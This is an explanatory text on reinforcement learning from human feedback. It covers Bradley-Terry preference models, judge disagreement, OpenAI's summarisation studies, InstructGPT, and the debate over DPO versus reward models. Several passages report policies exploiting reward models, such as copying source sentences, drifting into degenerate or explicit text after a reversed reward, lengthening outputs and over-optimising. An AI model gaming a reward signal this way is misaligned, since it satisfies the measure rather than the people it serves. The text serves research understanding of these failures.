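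The same formula applies to language models, except that the reward model usually gives one score to a whole answer instead of adding up scores for each step, as Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*. Judges often rate how much better one answer is, for example on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which answer won. Discarding the strength of the preference is a problem when judges disagree. The winning answer may also be wrong, only less so than the other.

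### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes about judges

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the model. The first is that preferences are never circular. The second is that a single number captures everything judges care about in an answer. The third is that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their numbers. The fourth is that comparisons are independent of each other and that it makes no difference who the judge is.

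Under these assumptions, a developer can predict comparisons that nobody has made. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both score differences are 1, so the difference between A and C is 2 and people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. But a real judge might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A because C is shorter, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

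When the assumptions fail, training still produces scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that these scores are the ones whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A developer can therefore change the learned reward by changing which pairs people compare, even if the judges' preferences stay the same.

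### When judges disagree

The assumptions most often fail because judges disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few users badly need the grant.

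Suppose 80% of students value the grant information at 0.4 and other content at 0.5, while the remaining 20% value them at 1 and 0. On average, the grant information is worth more, at 0.52 compared with 0.40. But each comparison records only which content a student prefers, not how much is at stake for them. If every student picks what they prefer, the grant information loses 80% of comparisons. Its fitted reward is then ln 4, or about 1.4, lower than that of the other content, and the policy learns to leave it out.

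Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more than two answers, the fitted rewards rank them by *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if judges' disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer, but the two can differ when some answers divide people more than others. Fitting a reward to numerical scores would avoid this problem by recovering the average. But an average gives a lot of weight to whoever holds the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

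They proposed predicting a range of values for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested this on a dataset where some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Ranking answers by the low end of the predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

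Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much worse the result can be when users disagree. They assume that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1 and a parameter $\beta$ that sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. Hesitation is useful because it reflects how weak a preference is. At $\beta = 2$, the high-income students in the example choose the other content only 55% of the time, because they hardly care, and the grant information wins 54% of all comparisons. At $\beta = 10$, people choose more reliably and the grant information wins only 42%.

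Gölz and colleagues define *distortion* as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 1.3 at $\beta = 2$ and 5 at $\beta = 10$. For large $\beta$, standard RLHF does at least about twice as badly as this limit. When training also has to keep the policy close to its starting point, as it usually does for language models, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

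An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the limit in both cases. Instead of using a Bradley-Terry reward model, it looks for a policy whose answers no other permitted policy would beat in a majority of comparisons. For example, if people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A by equal margins, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how much value existing chatbots lose.

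Other recent work tries to do better by using more information about the judges:

- **Reliability.** *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models that multiply the difference in scores by a reliability parameter for each judge, so that careless judges count for less. This helps with carelessness, but it still assumes that everybody shares the same underlying scores.
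- **Longer rankings.** *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal what types of judge a population contains. To identify them, developers need rankings of three or more answers.
- **Known groups.** Brodkey and colleagues train one policy that can answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The developer has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.
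- **Response times.** Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the fact that people tend to decide faster when they care more. They proved that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each judge is anonymous and answers only once.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on an existing experiment about choices over time, where it removed a bias that remained when they used the choices alone. The method assumes all judges need the same amount of evidence before they decide. Standard datasets for training language models do not record response times. A judge comparing two long answers may also spend most of the time reading, and the method would have to separate reading time from deciding time.

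## Summarisation from human feedback

Summarisation was an early test of whether reward modelling would work on language. It suited the method because people judge summaries faster than they write them, while automatic metrics measure their quality poorly. The standard metric, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, but a summary can share many words with the reference and still get the facts wrong. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched people's choices between two summaries about 57% of the time when both came from a model trained on demonstrations, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback.

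### A model that learned to copy

An OpenAI team made the first attempt at scale in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Paid workers, called *labellers*, saw four of the model's outputs at a time and picked the best. Five thousand choices were enough to train the model to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

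For summaries, the team collected 60,000 labels on each of two datasets. TL;DR (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") contains Reddit posts with summaries by the people who posted them. CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles with the highlights the news sites published beside them. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to these human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news.

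The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. Labellers slightly preferred a program that simply copied the first three sentences to the model.

Copying helps with accuracy because a copied sentence is usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on the reference summaries. They had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. But accuracy does not explain why labellers preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, because that is quick.

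The labellers and researchers judged quality differently. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller did so only about 40% of the time (the paper gives both 38% and 46%). Chance agreement would be 25%. The team also collected labels continuously during training, so a careless labeller's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed.

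### Better labels

Stiennon and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, changed how they collected the data. They filtered about 3 million Reddit posts down to 123,169, each with a reference summary of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts ask about relationships. Labellers made 64,832 pairwise comparisons of summaries in large batches, and the researchers retrained the models between batches.

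The researchers first made many comparisons themselves, then trained labellers and kept those whose judgements matched their own often enough. Labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, sometimes discussed disagreements over video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

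Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2 points) when comparing pairs of summaries from one of the supervised models, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4). Chance agreement would be 50%. Labellers therefore agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another, and most of the remaining disagreement probably arose because the task is difficult. Over the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers a little less often, about 73% of the time.

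Some pairs of summaries are so close in quality that people disagree about which is better. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found one pair in this dataset on which 22 votes split evenly and another on which all 22 were the same. Of the reward models they trained on 2,000 comparisons each, the model trained on a mix of easy and contested pairs was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained on the pairs with the highest agreement. The model trained on only the most contested pairs was the least accurate.

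### The reward model and PPO

Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on the Reddit reference summaries. Each reward model started as a copy of one of these models, with a new output layer that gives a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for a summary $y$ of a post $x$. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips, but without the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. For a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is $\ln\big(1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l))}\big)$.

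The policy also started from the fine-tuned model and was trained with *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), an RL algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The reward model scores only finished summaries, so PPO needs a way to divide the credit among tokens. It trains another network, the *value function*, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Roughly, if the prediction rises after a token, the token has a positive *advantage* $A$ and training makes it more probable. If the prediction falls, training makes the token less probable.

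PPO made four passes over each batch of summaries, and without some limit the policy could change too much on the strength of a few samples. For each token, PPO therefore maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the summary, and "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. A common choice for $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. A good token that had a probability of 0.10 then earns nothing more for rising above 0.12 until the policy writes new summaries.

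### The KL penalty

The clip limits each update, but many small updates can still take the policy a long way. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a *KL penalty* from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues had done:

$$R(x,y)=r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models.

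The penalty encourages the policy to keep exploring different summaries instead of settling on one kind. It also keeps the policy's summaries similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores are meaningful.

With $\beta = 0.05$, the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended at a divergence of 14, so its average penalty was 0.7. For comparison, when two summaries' scores differ by 0.7, the reward model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 67% of the time.

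Some algebra shows what the penalised reward asks for. The formula is the same as

$$R(x,y)=-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}},$$

and its average is highest when the policy is proportional to the denominator:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal policy is therefore the starting model with its answers reweighted by their scores, much like the filtered policies in Song and colleagues' definition of the generation-verification gap. At $\beta = 0.05$, raising a summary's score by 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to the others by about 7.4. PPO only approximates this policy. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues' policies were still well short of the ideal after 2 million samples.

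Without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' policy for cheerful text produced strings of repeated words such as "instantly easily easily". In another run, a coding error reversed the reward, but the penalty still kept the text close to natural language. Labellers had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

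### What the feedback bought

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models with human feedback. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better than the smaller one, though optimising a policy much further against the reward model eventually made its summaries worse.

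The feedback models scored higher partly because they wrote longer summaries than the references. To correct for this, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted people's choices from which model had written each summary and the ratio of the lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered the feedback models' scores by about 5 points, but the larger one still beat the references about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

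Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the larger feedback model's summaries a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the reference summaries and 20% for the supervised model's. The largest gains were in coverage, which is how much of the post's important content the summary includes.

The team then had the Reddit models summarise news articles without further training:

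| Source of the news summaries | Average length (characters) | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| T5 (11B, from Google), supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human references | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

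The feedback model's summaries were nearly as good as those of a model of the same size trained on news, though they were little more than half as long. This is good evidence that the feedback model had learned something about summaries in general.

The last row also changes how to interpret the 2019 results, because even these carefully trained labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference. In 20 cases where the preference was strong, the researchers found that 13 references left out a key point, often because they assumed the reader had seen the headline, and 10 included information that was not in the article. So on news, some of the labellers' apparent poor judgement was due to faults in the references. On Reddit posts, simple copying did poorly with the new labellers, whereas labellers in 2019 had preferred it to the references 97% of the time.

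### Testing the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model directly. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person performed the action, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. On news summaries, its choices matched those of labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

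The reward model's main weakness was a bias towards longer summaries. When an improvement made a summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Some of the other errors seem to come from the training data. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about two thirds of the time. Most of the dataset consists of posts asking for advice, where such an ending would fit. The larger model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time. But it preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, hardly better than chance, while the smaller model did so 84.6% of the time.

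### Would demonstrations have done as well?

These results show that a policy trained on comparisons can produce better summaries than the demonstrations it started from, but not that an hour spent comparing summaries teaches a model more than an hour spent writing them. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, while the feedback models also learned from thousands of hours of work by trained labellers. A fair test would have required paying those labellers to write summaries for the same number of hours and fine-tuning a model on the results. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said that it would have been prohibitively expensive.

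In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided fixed budgets of up to 20,000 training examples between demonstrations and comparisons, on four tasks that included summarising Reddit posts. To learn from comparisons, they mostly used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, the best mixtures contained more comparisons than demonstrations, as long as the model trained on some demonstrations first. On summarisation, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations.

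This favours comparisons, but their summarisation demonstrations were again Reddit users' own summaries, so the effect of writing quality still can't be separated from the effect of data type. The prices they cite also suggest that comparing is not always much cheaper than writing. One project estimated $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration, and another paid $0.67 for a human comparison.

### From summaries to chat assistants

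OpenAI then applied the method to a wide range of instructions to produce InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work and states that its method follows the two summarisation papers. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. Summarisation made up 4.2% of the prompts in the comparison data, while open-ended writing made up 45.6%.

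The training had three stages:

1. GPT-3 was fine-tuned on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.
2. A reward model learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so one reading of a prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons.
3. PPO trained the policy on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty at every token.

The third stage made the models worse on some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in some of the original training on general text.

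Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They also preferred the largest InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations, about 73% of the time. The contractors wrote these demonstrations themselves, so this is a better test than the Reddit study of whether training on comparisons beats imitating good writing. The budgets were still unequal, because InstructGPT was trained on the rankings as well as the demonstrations.

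OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later in 2022, while Llama 2 and early versions of Claude went through several rounds of it. The Reddit dataset became a standard benchmark for RLHF methods. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the original pipeline with open code and listed more than 20 details that matter in practice.

### Human comparisons in 2026

AI judges now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human comparison costs $1.30, while a model can write and label a pair of summaries for about $0.02. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data and measured how often the models' outputs beat the Reddit references. On summarisation, the AI-made data gave better results at every matched budget, and even $13,000 of human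 comparisons did not reach the best result from at most $1,000 of AI-made data. On general helpfulness, $13,000 of human data overtook the AI-made data for two of the three models.

The summarisation result is weaker evidence about human judgement than it seems. The human comparisons came from Stiennon and colleagues and covered summaries by Reddit users and models from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the summaries in the AI-made set. Banerjee and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the winning summaries before using the comparisons, so the outcome depended on the quality of the writing as well as the labels. The final judge was also a language model, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

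Leading developers do not publish how much of their preference data comes from people. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown, and many teams new to RLHF use no human data. Companies still buy comparisons from professional labellers, and chat products sometimes show users two answers and ask which they prefer. Lambert adds that the other main work people do at this stage of training is now writing prompts, which determine the tasks a model trains on, and supplying tasks at the limit of what models can do.

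## Why a reward model can beat fitting the same data directly

RLHF first trains a reward model on people's comparisons and then uses it to train the policy, although a developer could fit the policy to the comparisons directly. The extra step cannot add information about what people prefer. The policy generates new answers during training, but the reward model scores them, so they bring no new human judgements. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but cannot create any.

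Training a policy through a reward model usually works better than fitting it directly to the same data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industrial and open-source comparisons that found this. Two familiar explanations seem not to apply. The advantage does not seem to come from the policy learning through practice to recover from its mistakes, as in DAgger, because a language model normally cannot delete a token it has written. It also does not seem to come from reward models being smaller and therefore easier to learn, because developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy.

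### Direct preference optimisation

The best-known way to skip the detour is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It relies on the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x),$$

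where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Any policy can therefore serve as a reward model. Its score for an answer depends on how much more probable the answer has become since the start of training. Putting these scores into the usual loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ gives the DPO loss:

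$$\ln\left(1+\exp\left(-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right).$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05, both summaries are 50 tokens long, and training multiplies the probability of each token by $e^{0.2}$ in the preferred summary (a 22% rise) and by $e^{-0.2}$ in the rejected one (an 18% fall). The logarithms of these factors add up to 10 and −10, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Used as a reward model, the policy then predicts that people choose the preferred summary 73% of the time.

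DPO adjusts the policy to reduce this loss, without sampling any answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, notes that DPO still learns a reward model implicitly. Researchers call methods like DPO *offline* because these methods train on a fixed set of answers, whereas *online* methods train on answers that the policy itself generates.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

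Swamy and colleagues first proved that, under ideal conditions, training through a reward model gives the same result as fitting the data directly. The simplest version of their theorem leaves out the starting model. Each policy $\pi$ then defines a reward $r_\pi(x,y)=\ln\pi(y\mid x)$, the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the developer can train, $\mathcal R(\Pi)$ the set of rewards they define, and $\mathcal R$ the set of reward models the developer can train.

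The offline route looks for the policy $\hat\pi$ in $\Pi$ whose reward $r_{\hat\pi}$ makes the observed comparisons most probable. The two-stage route looks for the reward model $\hat r$ in $\mathcal R$ that does so, and then trains a policy to maximise this reward plus an entropy bonus $H(\pi)$, which favours varied answers. If $\mathcal R=\mathcal R(\Pi)$ and both routes find exact optima, then

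$$\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]+H(\pi)\Big)=\hat\pi.$$

The reward model and the offline route fit the same comparisons with the same set of functions, so they find the same function, $\hat r=\ln\hat\pi$. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}=e^{\ln\hat\pi}=\hat\pi$. RL therefore recovers the policy that the offline route had already found. This holds for any amount of data, however poorly it covers the possible answers. With a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, training a reward model and then running RL leads to the same policy as DPO, as long as $\Pi$ also contains the policies that would fit best if the network could represent any policy.

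### A shortcut through simple verifiers

In practice no training run finds an exact optimum from unlimited data, so it matters which functions a network learns most readily. Large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they could represent both. Swamy and colleagues propose that this explains the advantage of training a reward model first. If a simple verifier accounts for people's choices, the reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons, and RL can then find the best policy for that verifier. This two-step procedure only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple verifier, whereas fitting a policy directly to the comparisons requires searching all policies.

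They illustrate this with a maze. To judge a route, a reward model needs to learn only that good routes reach the goal without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell.

Suppose the maze has 100 cells, the walls are visible, and only the goal cell is unknown. There are 100 possible verifiers, one for each goal, and a few comparisons between routes may be enough to identify the right one. A search can then find the best direction from every cell without further comparisons. But there are $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, possible tables that list one of four directions for each cell. Someone who fits the table directly needs comparisons that reveal the right direction in each cell, including cells that few of the compared routes visit.

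The same applies to text. The probability a policy should give the next token depends on how good all the possible continuations are, so a policy has to store the results of looking ahead. A reward model only has to assess the finished answer. Converting a reward into its optimal policy is the hard part, and RL does it with computation instead of human judgements.

Both routes get the same information from the comparisons, but the two-stage route also assumes that a simple verifier explains them. When that assumption is true, it needs fewer comparisons. Swamy and colleagues proved that, if the network can represent the optimal policies for simple verifiers, RL on the best simple verifier gives the same policy as fitting the comparisons directly with only those policies allowed. They know of no convenient way to impose that restriction without first training a reward model.

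### The experiments on summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using the Reddit summarisation data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They fine-tuned each model on demonstrations, then trained both the offline policy and the reward model from that fine-tuned model, on the same comparisons.

For the online route they sampled 25 summaries of each post, had the reward model rank them, and applied the DPO loss to the best and worst. The loss function and training settings were the same on both routes, so the only difference was the pairs of summaries. They sampled all the summaries in one batch, so this is a simpler procedure than RL with PPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries of 600 posts with the human references. The conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

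| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not tested |
| Online DPO, starting from the demonstration model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online method was ahead by about 6 points at both model sizes when the two methods started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps. A reward model could also improve a policy that had already trained on the same comparisons. For the smaller model, it raised the offline policy's win rate by 9.6 points, compared with 2.5 points from a second pass over the data.

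A policy might win such comparisons by exploiting GPT-4o's biases. To check, Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies on the training objective, which combines the fit to the human comparisons with the KL penalty. A round of online training improved the offline policy on this measure too.

They also looked for evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. In best-of-N selection, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. Larger reward models did not improve results for the small policy either, but using a larger policy did. These results fit the idea that judging is simpler, but the evidence is indirect because, if people's choices are noisy, that noise may limit reward models of every size to the same performance.

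### Testing other explanations

Other researchers had offered different explanations for the online advantage, including that feedback on the policy's own answers is inherently more useful. Swamy and colleagues respond to this one with an argument rather than an experiment. The feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, they argue, and in principle one could calculate the best policy for that reward model without sampling.

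Another explanation is that offline methods cannot keep a policy close to its starting point on answers the data does not cover. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but earlier studies had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without fully closing it. Both routes in Swamy and colleagues' own experiments also used the same form of regularisation.

Extra samples might also make training easier even if they contain no new information, much as extra numbers make a sudoku easier to solve. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training. Win rates rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

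A fourth possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The original comparisons covered summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs from a single policy, which GPT-4o labelled. Offline DPO then won 56.8% of the time, and a further round of online training still raised this to 65.2%. But when the online route started from the demonstration model, it won 58.8%, only 2 points more than offline DPO. The researchers expected this small gain, since that run mostly replaced GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's imitation of them. They report no second offline pass in this test, so some of the rise to 65.2% may come from extra training.

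The remaining explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies to new kinds of answers. The evidence supported this. In best-of-N selection, ordinary reward models chose better summaries than DPO policies used as reward models. They were also better at predicting held-out human comparisons of the kind seen in training. The smaller model's likelihood score was 0.593 as an ordinary reward model, 0.567 when it scored answers by the policy's log-probability, and 0.526 when trained with DPO. Swamy and colleagues did not reject this explanation, but said that it leaves open why reward models generalise better.

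### Removing the asymmetry

If the advantage comes from the verifier being simpler than the policy, it should disappear when the verifier is no simpler. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* first made the policy's task easier by asking for two-word summaries, which require almost no looking ahead. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and the references, and judged the results. The smaller model won 6.3% of comparisons after fine-tuning on demonstrations, 21.9% after offline DPO and 23.2% after a further round of online training. The online round added only 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for summaries of normal length.

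They then made the verifier more complicated by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that takes word order into account, using references that the model never sees. A verifier would have to know the reference for every post to compute this score, and anyone who knew the references could copy them out. Further online training with the reward model did not help, scoring 0.352 compared with 0.354 for offline DPO. A second offline pass reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

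Both results match the prediction. The hypothesis also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons, which would be enough to determine the right policy directly. The data do not show this yet. In the paper's first version, the online route stayed 10 to 12 points ahead as the researchers varied the amount of training data, a larger lead than in the later results. Swamy and colleagues also expect, but did not test, a larger advantage on tasks that need more planning, such as those where an agent acts over many steps.

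### Verifying without being able to generate

Swamy and colleagues also used their hypothesis to explain why DPO policies make worse reward models. On their account, an ordinary reward model only has to learn to verify, while a policy used as a reward model has to learn something as complicated as a generator. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, where they prove that a policy can become a perfect verifier without becoming a competent generator.

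The proof constructs such a policy by multiplying the starting model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling. In DPO's scoring, every correct answer then scores exactly $\delta$ more than every wrong one, but the chance of producing a correct answer rises by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.05$ and $\delta=0.5$, that factor is about 22,000. If the starting model succeeds once in a trillion attempts, the new policy ranks answers perfectly but succeeds only about once in 45 million attempts.

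However, a policy that scores correct answers far enough above wrong ones can also generate correct answers. If every correct answer scores at least $\delta$ above every wrong one, the policy's odds of answering correctly must rise by a factor of at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At a margin of 1.5, that factor is about $10^{13}$, and the policy in the example would be right more than 90% of the time. The theorem still holds because perfect ranking needs only a positive margin.

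Razin and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training produces models that can check answers but not generate them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 networks of 10 points, each with one correct cycle and one incorrect ordering of the points. On 200 new networks, the DPO-style model picked the correct cycle 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. But the DPO-style model never generated a correct cycle when given one attempt at each training and test network. Networks of 8 and 12 points gave similar results.

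### Superficial cues

Another reason DPO policies judge poorly, according to Razin and colleagues, is that they rely too much on particular words. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Training that raises the score of "yes" tends to raise the score of "certainly" too, because the two have similar representations. A policy has to divide a fixed total probability among all possible next tokens, so making "yes" more probable can make "certainly" less probable, even though they mean the same thing.

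In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, a DPO-style model provably stays at 50% accuracy on tokens it has not seen in training, while an ordinary reward model can do better. In an experiment, both kinds of model were trained to prefer answers that agree with a statement, using four phrasings of agreement and four of disagreement. Both judged the original phrasings perfectly. On new phrasings, ordinary reward models were right 100% of the time and DPO-style models about 2%, far worse than guessing.

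On realistic data, the differences were smaller and did not always favour ordinary reward models. These are average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | DPO-style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
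| Mathematics | Mathematics, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, different dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Reliance on particular words explains the failures on reworded answers, but not why DPO-style models trained on chat did better on mathematics and code, a question Razin and colleagues leave open.

### Where the two accounts conflict

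Both groups find that a policy trained with DPO is usually worse than an ordinary reward model at judging familiar kinds of answer, but they disagree about the cause. Swamy and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning a generator. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is good evidence against that as a general explanation, because 1,000 examples were enough to train a policy that could verify answers without being able to generate them. The theorem alone is weaker evidence, because it shows that such a policy can exist but not how many examples are needed to learn it, and Swamy and colleagues' argument is about that number.

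The two accounts of why training through a reward model produces better policies are compatible. Razin and colleagues accept that one reason may be that verifying is easier than generating, and suggest reliance on superficial cues as another. Neither group measured how much each factor contributes.

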